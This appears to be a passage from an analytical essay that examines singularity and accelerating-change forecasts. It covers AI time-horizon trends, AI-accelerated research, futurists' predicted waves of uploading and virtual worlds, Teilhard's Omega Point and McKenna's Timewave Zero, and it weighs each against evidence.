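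The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers had so far been too weak to matter. In a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains, and later it might be thousands or millions of times greater. If machines also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if all this was true, computing power would then double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

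Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them, a condition he called "social shear". Hanson thought this sounded like ordinary economic history, because people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and the rate at which they could absorb change had long limited growth.

Hanson then turned to Yudkowsky's doublings, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He argued that if the pace of improvement depended on total human and machine thought, the pace should have tripled along with world population since 1930, but it hadn't. If it depended on the number of people designing computers, doubling that number next year should halve the doubling time, and he didn't think anyone would expect that.

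In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded that an infinite series of doublings was not a plausible scenario and said he had meant the passage to illustrate feedback. He still regarded the scenario as a minimum because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computers and any gain in intelligence. He thought he could build a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later, but gave no calculation for that range.

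Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, noticed that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably couldn't have done it without them, so the familiar doubling time already included the help of faster computers. Sullivan thought the obvious next step was for machines to come up with the ideas too, but he saw no reason this would make growth explosive rather than exponential.

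Vinge declined to defend a particular speed. He allowed for a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff or no singularity at all. If he had to bet, he would pick a very hard takeoff. His second choice was no singularity, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not argue for them.

Finney's threshold explains why faster computers had not sped up growth before 1998, but it also means that the record up to 1998 can't be used as evidence for the speed explosion. The idea could be tested only once machines did a substantial share of the research.

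### Time horizons

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

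GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of a little under an hour. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for models released since 2023. By then the measurements were becoming less precise, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In February 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours.

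These figures show a shorter doubling time, but not whether it will keep shrinking, because a change from one exponential trend to a faster one would produce the same figures.

In the forecasts behind its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave roughly equal weight to steady exponential growth in the horizon and to a curve on which doubling times keep shrinking, each 10 percent shorter than the last. The second curve has an interval ratio of 0.9, so it has a finite endpoint. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

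Because the endpoint is so close, a model's present ability barely affects the forecast. This curve reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 31 months if it starts at one hour and after 41 months if it starts at one second. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds only ten months. Under steady exponential growth with the same first doubling time, it would add more than four years.

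In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the group had given little justification for this curve and that it fitted METR's earlier data badly. As a rough check, we can run the curve backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, making each earlier doubling longer. This puts a two-second horizon in early 2017, two years before GPT-2. Titotal also found places where the group's code did not match its written description, and warned readers against basing major decisions on the results.

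Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thanked titotal, corrected several errors and moved the model's dates somewhat later. But he defended the shrinking doubling times, arguing that a system probably needs to learn less to go from one-month projects to two-month projects than to go from one-day projects to two-day projects. People have no clear maximum horizon, since they can work on a problem for years. If AI systems are to match people on tasks of every length, their measured horizon must at some point rise faster than any exponential.

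Lifland's second argument is a good reason to expect the horizon to become very large, perhaps infinite, but it gives little reason to expect infinite ability, because perfect reliability on the tested tasks would be enough to make the horizon infinite. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on average once every hundred hours of human-equivalent work has a horizon of about 69 hours, and one that never makes a fatal mistake has an infinite horizon. Ord also points out that a horizon measures duration, not speed. An agent that can work reliably for ever doesn't necessarily build its successor any sooner, so an infinite horizon wouldn't by itself drive the generation time towards zero.

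### Is AI research already speeding up?

A better test is whether AI systems speed up AI research. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

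This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop is real, and it answers part of Hanson's 1998 challenge. But a single doubling of the pace is consistent with different futures. In Moravec's equations, progress at twice the human pace means the endpoint is one doubling time away. On Hanson's view, cheaper thinking gives a one-time boost, after which growth continues at its usual rate. Any two measurements of a rising pace will fit a hyperbola. The hyperbola ends in October 2027 if we treat METR's earlier figure as the pace of October 2025, but in the summer of 2028 if we assign the figure to the middle of the period it covers.

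The next measurements will be more informative. The hyperbola that ends in October 2027 requires the pace to double again by April 2027 and once more by July. If the pace is still about twice the old one next summer, that hyperbola is wrong, even if the models have become impressive.

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave such AI at most a 50 percent chance of existing by the start of 2029. The contributors now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. Their forecasts rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research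 at one company, so they add little independent support to METR's finding. The forecasts concern what AI will be able to do by a certain date and don't require progress to become infinite.

In February 2026, the software engineer Cam Pedersen published a web page, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, in which he fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress to find a date when progress would become infinite. He arrived at 18 July 2034. The date depends entirely on one measure, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. A straight line fitted the other four, which include test scores and the amount of text a model produces per dollar, at least as well as a hyperbola. Pedersen concluded that his date measured people's excitement about AI rather than AI itself.

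Another of his four straight-line measures was the interval between releases of major models, which comes closest to a generation time. It is still a poor substitute, because several companies release models in turn and one long training run can lead to several releases. Training times have often grown longer, while a speed explosion would require them to shrink. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, took less than a week to train in 2012, while the largest language models of ten years later took months. Computers had become much faster in between, but researchers used the extra speed to train bigger models instead of finishing sooner. METR's figures show that each month of research now brings more progress, but neither they nor the other data here show generation times heading towards zero.

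## The predicted future waves: AI, uploading, virtual worlds and hyperspace

A curve fitted to past transitions can give dates for future ones but can't describe them. Korotayev's equation put transitions in 2011, 2020 and 2024 but didn't specify what would happen in those years. Anyone who names the coming waves has to take the names from elsewhere, usually current research or science fiction.

One list of predicted future waves is AI, uploading, virtual worlds and hyperspace. The futurists Kurzweil, Moravec, Alex Vikoulov and John Smart each predict some of these, but none of them lists these four in this order. AI here means a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer. A virtual world is a computer-generated place that people experience from the inside, through a headset or perhaps one day through their nerves. "Hyperspace"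 has several meanings, so the forecast depends on which one a writer intends.

### Four futurists, four sequences

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored in atoms, DNA, brains and technology, respectively. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and in the sixth, their combined intelligence spreads from Earth until it fills the universe.

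*Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's best-known predictions, that AI will do everything a human being can do by 2029 and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it by 2045. He also describes how the first leads to the second. Better scans let researchers model the brain region by region, and the models supply the software for human-level machines. Those machines redesign themselves and develop nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. Nanobots in the brain's capillaries then create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add machine intelligence to human intelligence. The machine part at least doubles every year while the biological part stays the same, so machines soon do most of the thinking. He expected uploading by about 2040.

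Vikoulov, a Russian-American futurist who runs the media company Ecstadelic, expects virtual worlds to become perfectly convincing in about 2035, which he calls the Simulation Singularity. He expects uploading around the same time. A couple of decades later, people might each run their own virtual universe. *The Syntellect Emergence* (Vikoulov, 2016) also predicts a Cybernetic Singularity, in which people, superintelligent machines and trillions of sensors join in a single global mind. This would follow human-level AI and "exocortices", devices that extend the brain. Vikoulov sees the last stage as the endgame of evolution and identifies it with God. *The Omega Singularity Cosmological Model* (Vikoulov, 2017) calls this stage the Omega Singularity. His publisher's announcement of a later book, *The Omega Singularity* (Titovskaya, 2021), describes it as "admittedly highly speculative".

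In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) describes a future in which people use virtual reality to spend more and more time in remote or simulated bodies, until they no longer need their own. Machines keep the brain alive, and electronics gradually replace it as it fails, which completes the upload. The uploaded person then lives among AIs in an economy where everyone has to earn memory and computing time. A human mind with a simulated body is too slow to compete, so it replaces its simulated senses, and later its inner thought processes, with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing human remains.

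Moravec predicts that robots will spread through space and turn matter into computers. He calculates that the solar system could hold 10^30 simulated cities of a million people each, even if storing one bit took a hundred atoms. In *The Senses Have No Future* (1997), he adds that a faster wave of conversion into cyberspace will overtake the robots and become "a bubble of Mind" expanding at nearly the speed of light.

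Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, expects intelligence to move inward instead. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he compares the universe to a growing organism. Identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages of development, and he thinks civilisations do too. Their computing would take up less and less space, time, energy and matter, until they lived in something like a black hole. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), Smart suggests that all these civilisations might then meet almost at once and compare what they had learned.

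| Futurist | Order | Dates | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | atoms, DNA, brains, technology, merger with machines, a universe full of intelligence | human-level AI in 2029, uploading about 2040, Singularity in 2045 | each epoch provides the means of creating the next |
| Vikoulov | Simulation Singularity, Cybernetic Singularity, Omega Singularity | the first about 2035 | exponential growth in computing, and minds that become more connected |
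| Moravec | virtual reality, uploading, uploads turn into AIs, space becomes cyberspace | human-like robots soon after 2030 | competition for matter, space and computing time |
| Smart | machine intelligence, ever denser computing, black-hole-like state | none | a universal pattern of development |

All four start from accelerating technology, but they disagree even about whether intelligence expands or contracts. Smart has proposed testing two predictions, that a civilisation's stray radio signals should stop once it starts to move inward, and that planets with signs of life should be rarer in the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone. Astronomers can't yet test either one, because they have never detected such signals and can't survey the galaxy for planets with life. The lack of signals is by itself weak evidence that civilisations move inward. *The Transcension Hypothesis*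 (Nicholas, 2012) mentions the more common explanation, that life is very rare and the distances are immense.

Smart is also unsure whether anybody would survive the journey. In an interview that IEET published, he asks whether civilisations would enter black holes as conscious beings or only as informational "seeds".

### Where hyperspace would be

In geometry, hyperspace is space with more than three dimensions. String theory, an attempt to unify physics, needs six or seven extra dimensions. If any of them were large enough, gravity would have a different strength at short distances, but in 2020 physicists at the University of Washington found no difference down to about a twentieth of a millimetre. Smaller dimensions may exist, but they would be too small for people to enter.

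Science-fiction writers use hyperspace as a shortcut for travelling faster than light. The nearest thing in physics is engineered spacetime, such as a wormhole, which is a tunnel between distant places. Wolfram's *Faster than Light in Our Model of Physics* considers whether travellers could use tunnels left over from the beginning of the universe or build new ones, and suggests that this might turn out to be an engineering problem. According to general relativity, though, a tunnel wide enough to travel through would need negative energy to hold it open, and nobody knows how to produce enough of it. *The Future*, a 1990s web page about possible stages of evolution, calls the arrival of wormholes, time machines and made-to-order universes the "Second Singularity", and suggests that it is perhaps a million years away, or perhaps much sooner.

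Hyperspace can also be a figure of speech for virtual worlds or for Smart's "inner space". Vikoulov writes of leaving our "space-time dimension" for virtual worlds of our own design. Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, describes Smart's civilisations as leaving space-time soon after they learn to contact others. But someone in a virtual world has left ordinary space only in the sense that a reader absorbed in a novel has. The computer running the virtual world still takes up room, uses power and gives off heat. In this figurative sense, hyperspace is the same wave as virtual worlds, so listing both counts it twice.

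### Uploading or AI first?

If each wave causes the next, the waves must come in a particular order, and futurists have long disagreed about whether AI or uploading comes first. Hanson argued in the transhumanist magazine Extropy (1994) that uploading would come first. He assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Copying a brain could be easier, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in.

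Hanson's method of uploading needs a sufficiently powerful computer and a scan that records the state and connections of every small unit of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse. It also needs a good model of how each kind of unit responds to its neighbours. Nobody would have to know how the units together produce a thought. Once an upload could work for a living, investors would pay to make more, and uploads could copy themselves until wages fell to about the cost of running an upload.

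Yudkowsky took the opposite view in a mailing-list post, *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He repeated an estimate that, at current rates of progress, an effort like the Manhattan Project could upload one person in 2040. He thought uploading was ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch and expected AI a decade earlier, though he gave no calculation. He added that the first upload would be enough to start a singularity, because its owners could speed it up. So even for Yudkowsky, the order depended on the relative difficulty of the two projects, and either could have come first and led to the other.

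AI came before uploading, but Hanson was right that people could reproduce intelligence without understanding it. He expected engineers to do this by copying brains. Instead, they got most of the way by training networks on enormous amounts of human writing, and the networks acquired many human abilities in ways their makers still only partly understand. Kurzweil's chain of causes also failed at this point, because developers created the software for AI without the detailed brain models he had expected to supply it.

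AI might now lead to uploading, since programs already trace nerve cells through brain images far faster than people can. But an earlier wave can also take away the demand for a later one. In Hanson's scenario, investors pay for uploads because no AI can do the same work. If AI systems already do it more cheaply, uploading would need other customers, such as people who hope to survive their own deaths.

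Virtual worlds are also in the wrong place on the list. Hanson and Moravec agree that an upload without a body or surroundings would lose its mind, much as people begin to hallucinate after hours in a sensory-deprivation tank. So unless every upload gets a robot body from its first day, convincing virtual worlds have to arrive before uploading or together with it.

### The gaps between the predicted waves

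In Kurzweil's chart of the past, the last gap is the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. His two famous predictions, for 2029 and 2045, are sixteen years apart. If the pace of change doubled every decade, as he claims, a fourteen-year gap in the late 1970s should have shrunk to about five months by 2029.

Adding uploading to his list makes the dates 2029, 2040 and 2045. The gaps are then eleven and five years, and the acceleration returns. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the acceleration depends on whether uploading counts as a wave.

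The intervals between Vikoulov's dates don't shrink either. He expects the Simulation Singularity and uploading around 2035, and privately run universes some twenty years later. He bases the first date on the price-performance of computing doubling every year, and illustrates this growth by noting that forty doublings multiply a quantity a trillion times. But predicting a date this way also requires knowing how much computing the goal needs. Fifteen doublings from 2020 to 2035 would multiply price-performance about 33,000 times. He doesn't explain why that gain would make a simulation indistinguishable from reality.

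Further from Earth, the speed of light lengthens the gaps between waves. Nothing sent from Earth can reach the far side of the Milky Way in less than about 75,000 years, or the Andromeda galaxy in less than 2.5 million. Kurzweil's sixth epoch could start soon after the fifth, but filling even one galaxy would take longer than all of recorded history. He admits that the timing depends on whether intelligence can get around the speed of light. He sees hints that it might, but calls the idea highly speculative.

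These forecasts depend on engineered spacetime, because without it the acceleration ends at about the edge of the solar system. Smart's route avoids this problem by making everything smaller, so that signals travel shorter distances, but the shrinking can't continue indefinitely either. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that no civilisation could keep up Moore's law for more than about 600 years.

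### The forecasts in December 2026

AI is ahead of most old forecasts. In polls of AI researchers from 2012 and 2013, summarized by EncycloSearch, the typical respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project brought forward its expected date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which seemed far too early when he made it, now looks unremarkable.

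The forecasts behind his date have been less accurate than the date itself. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2020. A graphics card at roughly that price performed about 3 × 10^13, some three hundred times fewer. He also expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain by 2025, but neuroscience is nowhere near that. During the 2020s, he expected factories the size of household appliances that could make almost anything from cheap raw materials, and there is no sign of them.

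Moravec did better on hardware. He estimated that doing the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, takes a billion instructions a second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. In 1997 he expected personal computers to reach that speed by 2030, and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) moved the arrival of suitable cheap machines to the 2020s. A $700 graphics card passed ten trillion arithmetic operations a second in 2017. The human-like robots he expected a few years later have not appeared, and robots still lag far behind people at most physical work.

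Researchers are still far from being able to upload a human mind. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simple computer model, which correctly predicted many of the cells that a fly uses to feed and groom itself. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many nerve cells as the fly's and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

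A wiring diagram is also only part of what Hanson's method requires, since it doesn't show each unit's state or how the unit responds. In 1986 biologists published most of the wiring of a roundworm with 302 nerve cells, but forty years later they still can't reproduce everything the worm does, and nobody has uploaded a mouse or a person.

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Backbones and Blueprints Report* defines the metaverse as a lasting, shared virtual environment that adds to reality or even replaces it, usually entered through a headset. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to pursue the metaverse as a mass product. Its virtual and augmented reality division lost about $19 billion in 2025. In January 2026, Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's staff, closed several game studios and moved money towards wearable devices such as AI glasses.

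Virtual worlds are popular, but mostly on ordinary screens. More than 100 million people a day used the game platform Roblox in 2025. This doesn't refute Vikoulov's forecast, which has nine years left, but he expected people to be sharing fully immersive experiences by about 2030 instead of looking at flat screens. Faster computers alone also could not have fixed the weak demand for headsets.

Hyperspace has no forecast to check. No known technology can reach extra dimensions or build a wormhole, and there is no early prototype whose progress anyone could measure.

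### Waves chosen to fit

A writer who can choose the waves after the fact can get almost any pattern. For example, two lists of important events from the last ten years of AI give opposite trends. The first list is AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol (2016), the transformer design behind modern language models (2017), GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). The gaps are one, two and four years, so AI appears to be slowing down. The second list is the first GPT model (2018), ChatGPT (2022), OpenAI's first reasoning model (2024) and the first popular coding agents (2025). The gaps are four, two and one years, so AI appears to be speeding up, and if the gaps kept halving, the series would end in 2026.

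Forecasters can also adjust what counts as an arrival. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took it for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. A forecaster who wants AI to have arrived early can use that date, while one who wants a later date can insist on the terms of Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which require interviews lasting hours. Similarly, the virtual-worlds wave could have begun with the first online worlds, with cheap headsets or with Facebook's renaming as Meta, or it could still be years away.

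Vikoulov's Cybernetic Singularity is especially hard to date. In his 2017 article, he writes both that we are entering its era now and that we will be approaching it "in a decade or so". In 2020 he expected its early stages to follow shared multisensory virtual reality, a couple of decades away. The list also varies. The Lifeboat Foundation (2026) summarizes his book as five stages, from the emergence of mind to a universal mind, that don't include the Simulation Singularity.

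A fair test would specify in advance what each wave will be, when it will come and what would count as its arrival. Kurzweil's bet nearly does this for one wave, AI. If he wins, he will have been right about AI, but that won't show that uploading comes next or that it will follow after a shorter gap than the one before.

### Could AI bring the rest?

Proponents answer much of this well by arguing that the order and spacing of the later waves hardly matter, because AI will soon do the inventing. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to make progress much faster in every field, and Kurzweil calculates that scientists who think a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. If they are right, the slow pace of brain mapping by human researchers doesn't show how fast machines could do it.

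Some evidence already supports this. Software traced most of the fly's nerve cells, but people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Better AI could do most of that work. AI can also build virtual worlds. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in for a few minutes.

The argument works only if a shortage of thinking is holding back the later waves. This is fairly plausible for virtual worlds, although headsets still have to become light and cheap and people have to want them. Uploading also needs a great deal of physical work. In 2024, researchers published images of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue that take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Images of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up well over a million times as much, and somebody would have to build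 the microscopes, slice the tissue and find out what the images leave out.

The reply is also incompatible with using history to predict the schedule. If AI brings everything else within a few years, there is one great transition followed by a burst of inventions in no particular order, and the shrinking gaps between farming, printing and steam don't show when the burst will come or what it will include. People, or the machines themselves, would also have to want the inventions. The AIs Moravec describes have little use for human uploads, and a society with plenty of AI workers might spend its money on something else.

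Even unlimited intelligence might not be enough to engineer spacetime, because the laws of physics might not allow it. A superintelligence might find out much sooner than we would whether wormholes that people can use are possible and, if so, how to make one.

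## The Omega Point in Teilhard, McKenna and Russell

Vikoulov calls the last stage of evolution the Omega Singularity, borrowing from Teilhard, who described an endpoint but never dated it. Teilhard was a palaeontologist as well as a Jesuit, and he helped study the fossils of Peking Man during his long stay in China. He wrote his main book there between 1938 and 1940, but the Church authorities would not let him publish it. It came out in France in 1955, a few months after his death, and in English as *The Phenomenon of Man* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1959).

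### Convergence on a round Earth

Teilhard starts from the fact that people have an inner life. Because people are made of matter and evolved by small steps, he concludes that all matter must have at least a trace of an inner side. Sherman's *An Ever Diverse Pair* quotes his demand for an account of the universe that covers "the interior as well as the exterior of things". In a stone this trace of consciousness is too faint to notice, but it grows as matter becomes more complex, from molecules to cells, then to animals with nervous systems and finally to animals with large brains.

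With human beings, consciousness becomes aware of itself. An animal knows things, but a person also knows that she knows them. People can pass their thoughts on, so thoughts accumulate and connect. Teilhard calls the result the *noosphere*, from the Greek word for mind. It is a layer of thought around the Earth, as the biosphere is a layer of life.

Before humans, evolution mostly branched into separate species. Humans spread across the whole planet but remained one species, and because the Earth is a globe, groups that moved apart eventually met again. Population growth pressed them closer together, and trade, science and even war connected them. Teilhard suggests that humanity might have become nothing at all on a surface without limits, where groups could have drifted apart for ever, because civilisation owes so much to this compression.

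Teilhard expects the noosphere to keep converging until it closes around a single centre, which he calls Omega. He thinks people would not dissolve into it, because persons are the highest thing evolution has produced and a merger that erased them would be a step backwards. In a passage quoted in Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard*, he concludes that the universal future "could not be anything else but the Hyper-Personal".

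He then argues that Omega must already exist, for two reasons. First, love is the only force that can unite persons without erasing them, and people can't love a centre that does not yet exist. Second, thinking beings would stop striving if they believed everything they achieved would perish, and a centre that depended on the Earth would perish with it. He concludes that Omega must be both the last stage of evolution and independent of it. *The Cosmo-Mystic*, an account of Teilhard's thought, explains that he identified Omega with Christ.

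Teilhard's argument requires the Earth's surface to be finite, but it doesn't add up intervals, so the time needed to reach Omega could be any length. He thought evolution was speeding up, but he placed the end immensely far in the future. The convergence he described could continue even if each step took longer than the one before.

The compression Teilhard relied on may be weakening as population growth slows, although communications now connect people more closely than crowding ever did. His claim that convergence needs a centre that is already real is a more serious problem, because two stars of equal mass circle a point halfway between them with nothing there. His argument about striving is no better, because it would show at most that people need to believe in Omega. Teilhard wasn't certain that everyone would converge, and in his last chapter he allows that humanity might split between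 those who accept Omega and those who refuse it.

### Medawar's review

Teilhard asked his readers to treat the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". Peter Medawar, a British immunologist who had just won a Nobel prize, reviewed it as one in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. He wrote of Teilhard that "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself".

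Medawar's best example is Teilhard's use of the word "energy". Teilhard distinguishes the energy that physicists measure from a "radial" energy that draws things towards greater complexity, but he gives no way to measure the second kind. Medawar suggested that it might correspond to information, which engineers had learned to define fairly exactly, but he thought it silly to equate information with consciousness. A telephone directory, for example, contains a lot of information but is presumably not conscious.

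Some of Teilhard's defenders reply that the book is theology or poetry, but that is hard to reconcile with what he asked of his readers. Biologists have given a better answer, which drops radial energy but keeps his account of evolution. Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the founders of modern evolutionary genetics, rejected the idea that evolution has a built-in direction but admired Teilhard's description of it as "groping" its way forward. *This View of Life* (2019), by the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, calls Teilhard's book "scientifically prophetic in many ways" and presents itself as an updated version of it. Evolution has repeatedly combined separate units into larger ones, such as cells into bodies and insects into colonies. Human culture is a second system of inheritance, and it lets large groups act almost like single organisms.

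This is a good defence of the noosphere, but it doesn't extend to Omega. Natural selection can favour cooperation within a group when groups compete, and a group that included all of humanity would have no competitors. Wilson's biology therefore gives no reason to expect the final merger, let alone a centre that exists before it.

### McKenna's wave

McKenna moved the endpoint into his own lifetime. In *Terence McKenna’s Psychedelic Compressionism*, a biography excerpt, St John (2023) reports that when McKenna was asked how he differed from Teilhard, he answered, "he's me without drugs or immediacy". McKenna also suspected that people would have taken him more seriously if he had put the end in the remote future.

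McKenna's theory, Timewave Zero, began in 1971 at La Chorrera in the Colombian Amazon, where he took large amounts of psilocybin mushrooms and became convinced that the *I Ching* contained a map of time. The *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, has 64 hexagrams, figures made of six lines, each broken or unbroken. Their traditional order, the King Wen sequence, looks fairly random.

In *Derivation of the Timewave from the King Wen Sequence of Hexagrams*, McKenna counts how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. This gives 64 numbers between 1 and 6, with no fives and exactly three even numbers for every odd one. When he graphs the numbers and rotates a copy of the graph by 180 degrees, the two fit together at the ends. A computer generated more than 27,000 random sequences with hexagrams paired in the same way, and only four had all three properties. *Temporal Resonance*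 (McKenna, 1987) correctly gives the odds as one in 6,750, but *Derivation* gives one in 3,770. The result may show that somebody arranged the hexagrams on purpose, although McKenna chose the three properties after studying the sequence. It doesn't show whether the arrangement describes history.

McKenna then treated the doubled graph as one line of a hexagram. He placed six copies side by side for the six lines, laid two copies three times as large over them for the hexagram's two halves, and covered everything with one copy six times as large. He reduced this figure to 384 numbers, one for each line in the 64 hexagrams, and assigned each number to a day. The full wave repeats the pattern at successively larger and smaller scales, each differing from the next by a factor of 64. A fall in the wave means more "novelty", McKenna's word for connection and complexity, and a rise means a return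 to habit. The wave reaches zero only once, at the end of history.

Meyer (2014), in *The Zero Date Reconsidered*, lists the main cycles. Peter Meyer wrote the Timewave software and worked on the theory with McKenna for years. Every cycle runs until the zero point, which McKenna put at 6 a.m. Colombian time on 21 December 2012, so each shorter cycle takes up the last sixty-fourth of the longer one:

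| Length of cycle | Start | Wait until the next cycle starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,306 years | about 2300 BC | 4,239 years |
| 24,576 days (67 years) | 8 September 1945 | 24,192 days |
| 384 days | 3 December 2011 | 378 days |
| 6 days | 15 December 2012 | 5 days 22 hours |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 3:45 a.m. on the last day | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 2 minutes 7 seconds | 5:57:53 a.m. | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
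| 2 seconds | 5:59:58 a.m. | 1.9 seconds |

The waits form a geometric series with a ratio of 1/64. From September 1945 onwards, they add up to 24,192/(1 − 1/64) = 24,576 days, and infinitely many cycles start in the last two seconds. If the cycles followed one another instead of overlapping, the 24,576-day cycle and all the shorter ones would last 24,966 days in total, more than a year longer.

Because the ratio is so small, the acceleration is almost impossible to observe in advance. The next cycle in the table after 1945 starts in December 2011, only 384 days before the end. Until then, people could judge the theory only by comparing the wave's ups and downs with historical events.

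The infinite series may also have been a late addition. Watkins (2010), a mathematician who studied the theory, reports that McKenna's original version extended the pattern to ever larger scales and that Meyer added ever smaller scales when he programmed the wave in 1986. Meyer maintains that the smaller scales were implicit from the start.

### How McKenna chose 2012

The construction produces a curve with a zero point, but someone has to choose the date of that point. In his 1987 article, McKenna says he chose 22 December 2012 because it gave the "best fit" with the historical record. He adds that he was amazed to learn later that a great cycle of the Maya calendar ended on the same day.

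Meyer gives a different account. McKenna assumed that a very novel event must have happened 24,576 days before the end, and he chose the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Adding that many days gives 18 November 2012. Under the influence of the Maya calendar, he then moved the end to 22 December and, around 1991, to 21 December.

The two accounts may both be partly true. Meyer's *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory* quotes *The Invisible Landscape*, the 1975 book in which McKenna and his brother Dennis already counted a 67-year cycle from the atomic bomb and put the end "around the year 2012". McKenna therefore probably got the year by counting from Hiroshima and took the exact day from the Maya.

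The end date depends on the choice of Hiroshima. Meyer mentions the assassination of John F. Kennedy as another candidate, and counting from that day would put the end of history on 6 March 2031. The date also assumes a major fall in the wave 24,576 days before the zero point, but Meyer found that the wave is beginning to rise there, which is supposed to mean a return to habit. Moving the end to December put Hiroshima 33 days earlier on the curve, in a stretch where the wave changes little.

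### The half twist

Watkins had just finished his doctorate when he met McKenna at Palenque in Mexico in early 1996. He had reduced the construction of the 384 numbers to a single formula, which he sets out in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*. Each number is the sum of two positive terms. One measures how far apart the forward and rotated graphs are at a given point, and the other how much their slopes differ. Both terms combine the small, medium and large copies, with weights of 1, 3 and 6.

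McKenna's book did not mention that the formula also reverses the sign of half the slopes before combining them. Meyer had discovered this step in 1994, and a footnote in his software manual calls it "the mysterious 'half twist'" and says the reason for it is "not well understood at present".

The step matters because the numbers are supposed to describe the shape of the figure at each point. Suppose the weighted differences in slope at some point are 2, 6 and 12, which add up to 20. At another point with the same shape, the half twist may reverse the sign of the middle one, making the total 8. The result depends on where the point falls in the sequence as well as on its shape, so it doesn't measure what McKenna said it did.

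McKenna couldn't remember why the step was there, and the programmers who helped him in the 1970s may have introduced it. According to Watkins, McKenna conceded that the theory seemed to have "no basis in rational thought". He published the critique on his own website and summarized it fairly in *Watkins Answered*, but he didn't give up the theory. The physicist John Sheliak recalculated the wave without the half twist, and McKenna presented the result as an improvement and released new software. *The Four Number Sets* covers the resulting competing versions of the 384 numbers.

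Meyer defends this approach in *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*. He argues that leaving out the half twist produces a slightly different wave, and that if this wave matches history at least as well, Watkins has helped to correct the theory. This answers the charge that one step was arbitrary. But McKenna had spent twenty years showing audiences how well the old wave matched history. If a wave with different numbers matches equally well, the match was never a demanding test, and if it matches worse, the theory has lost its main evidence. Meyer also admits that novelty is hard to define well enough to assign values to historical events.

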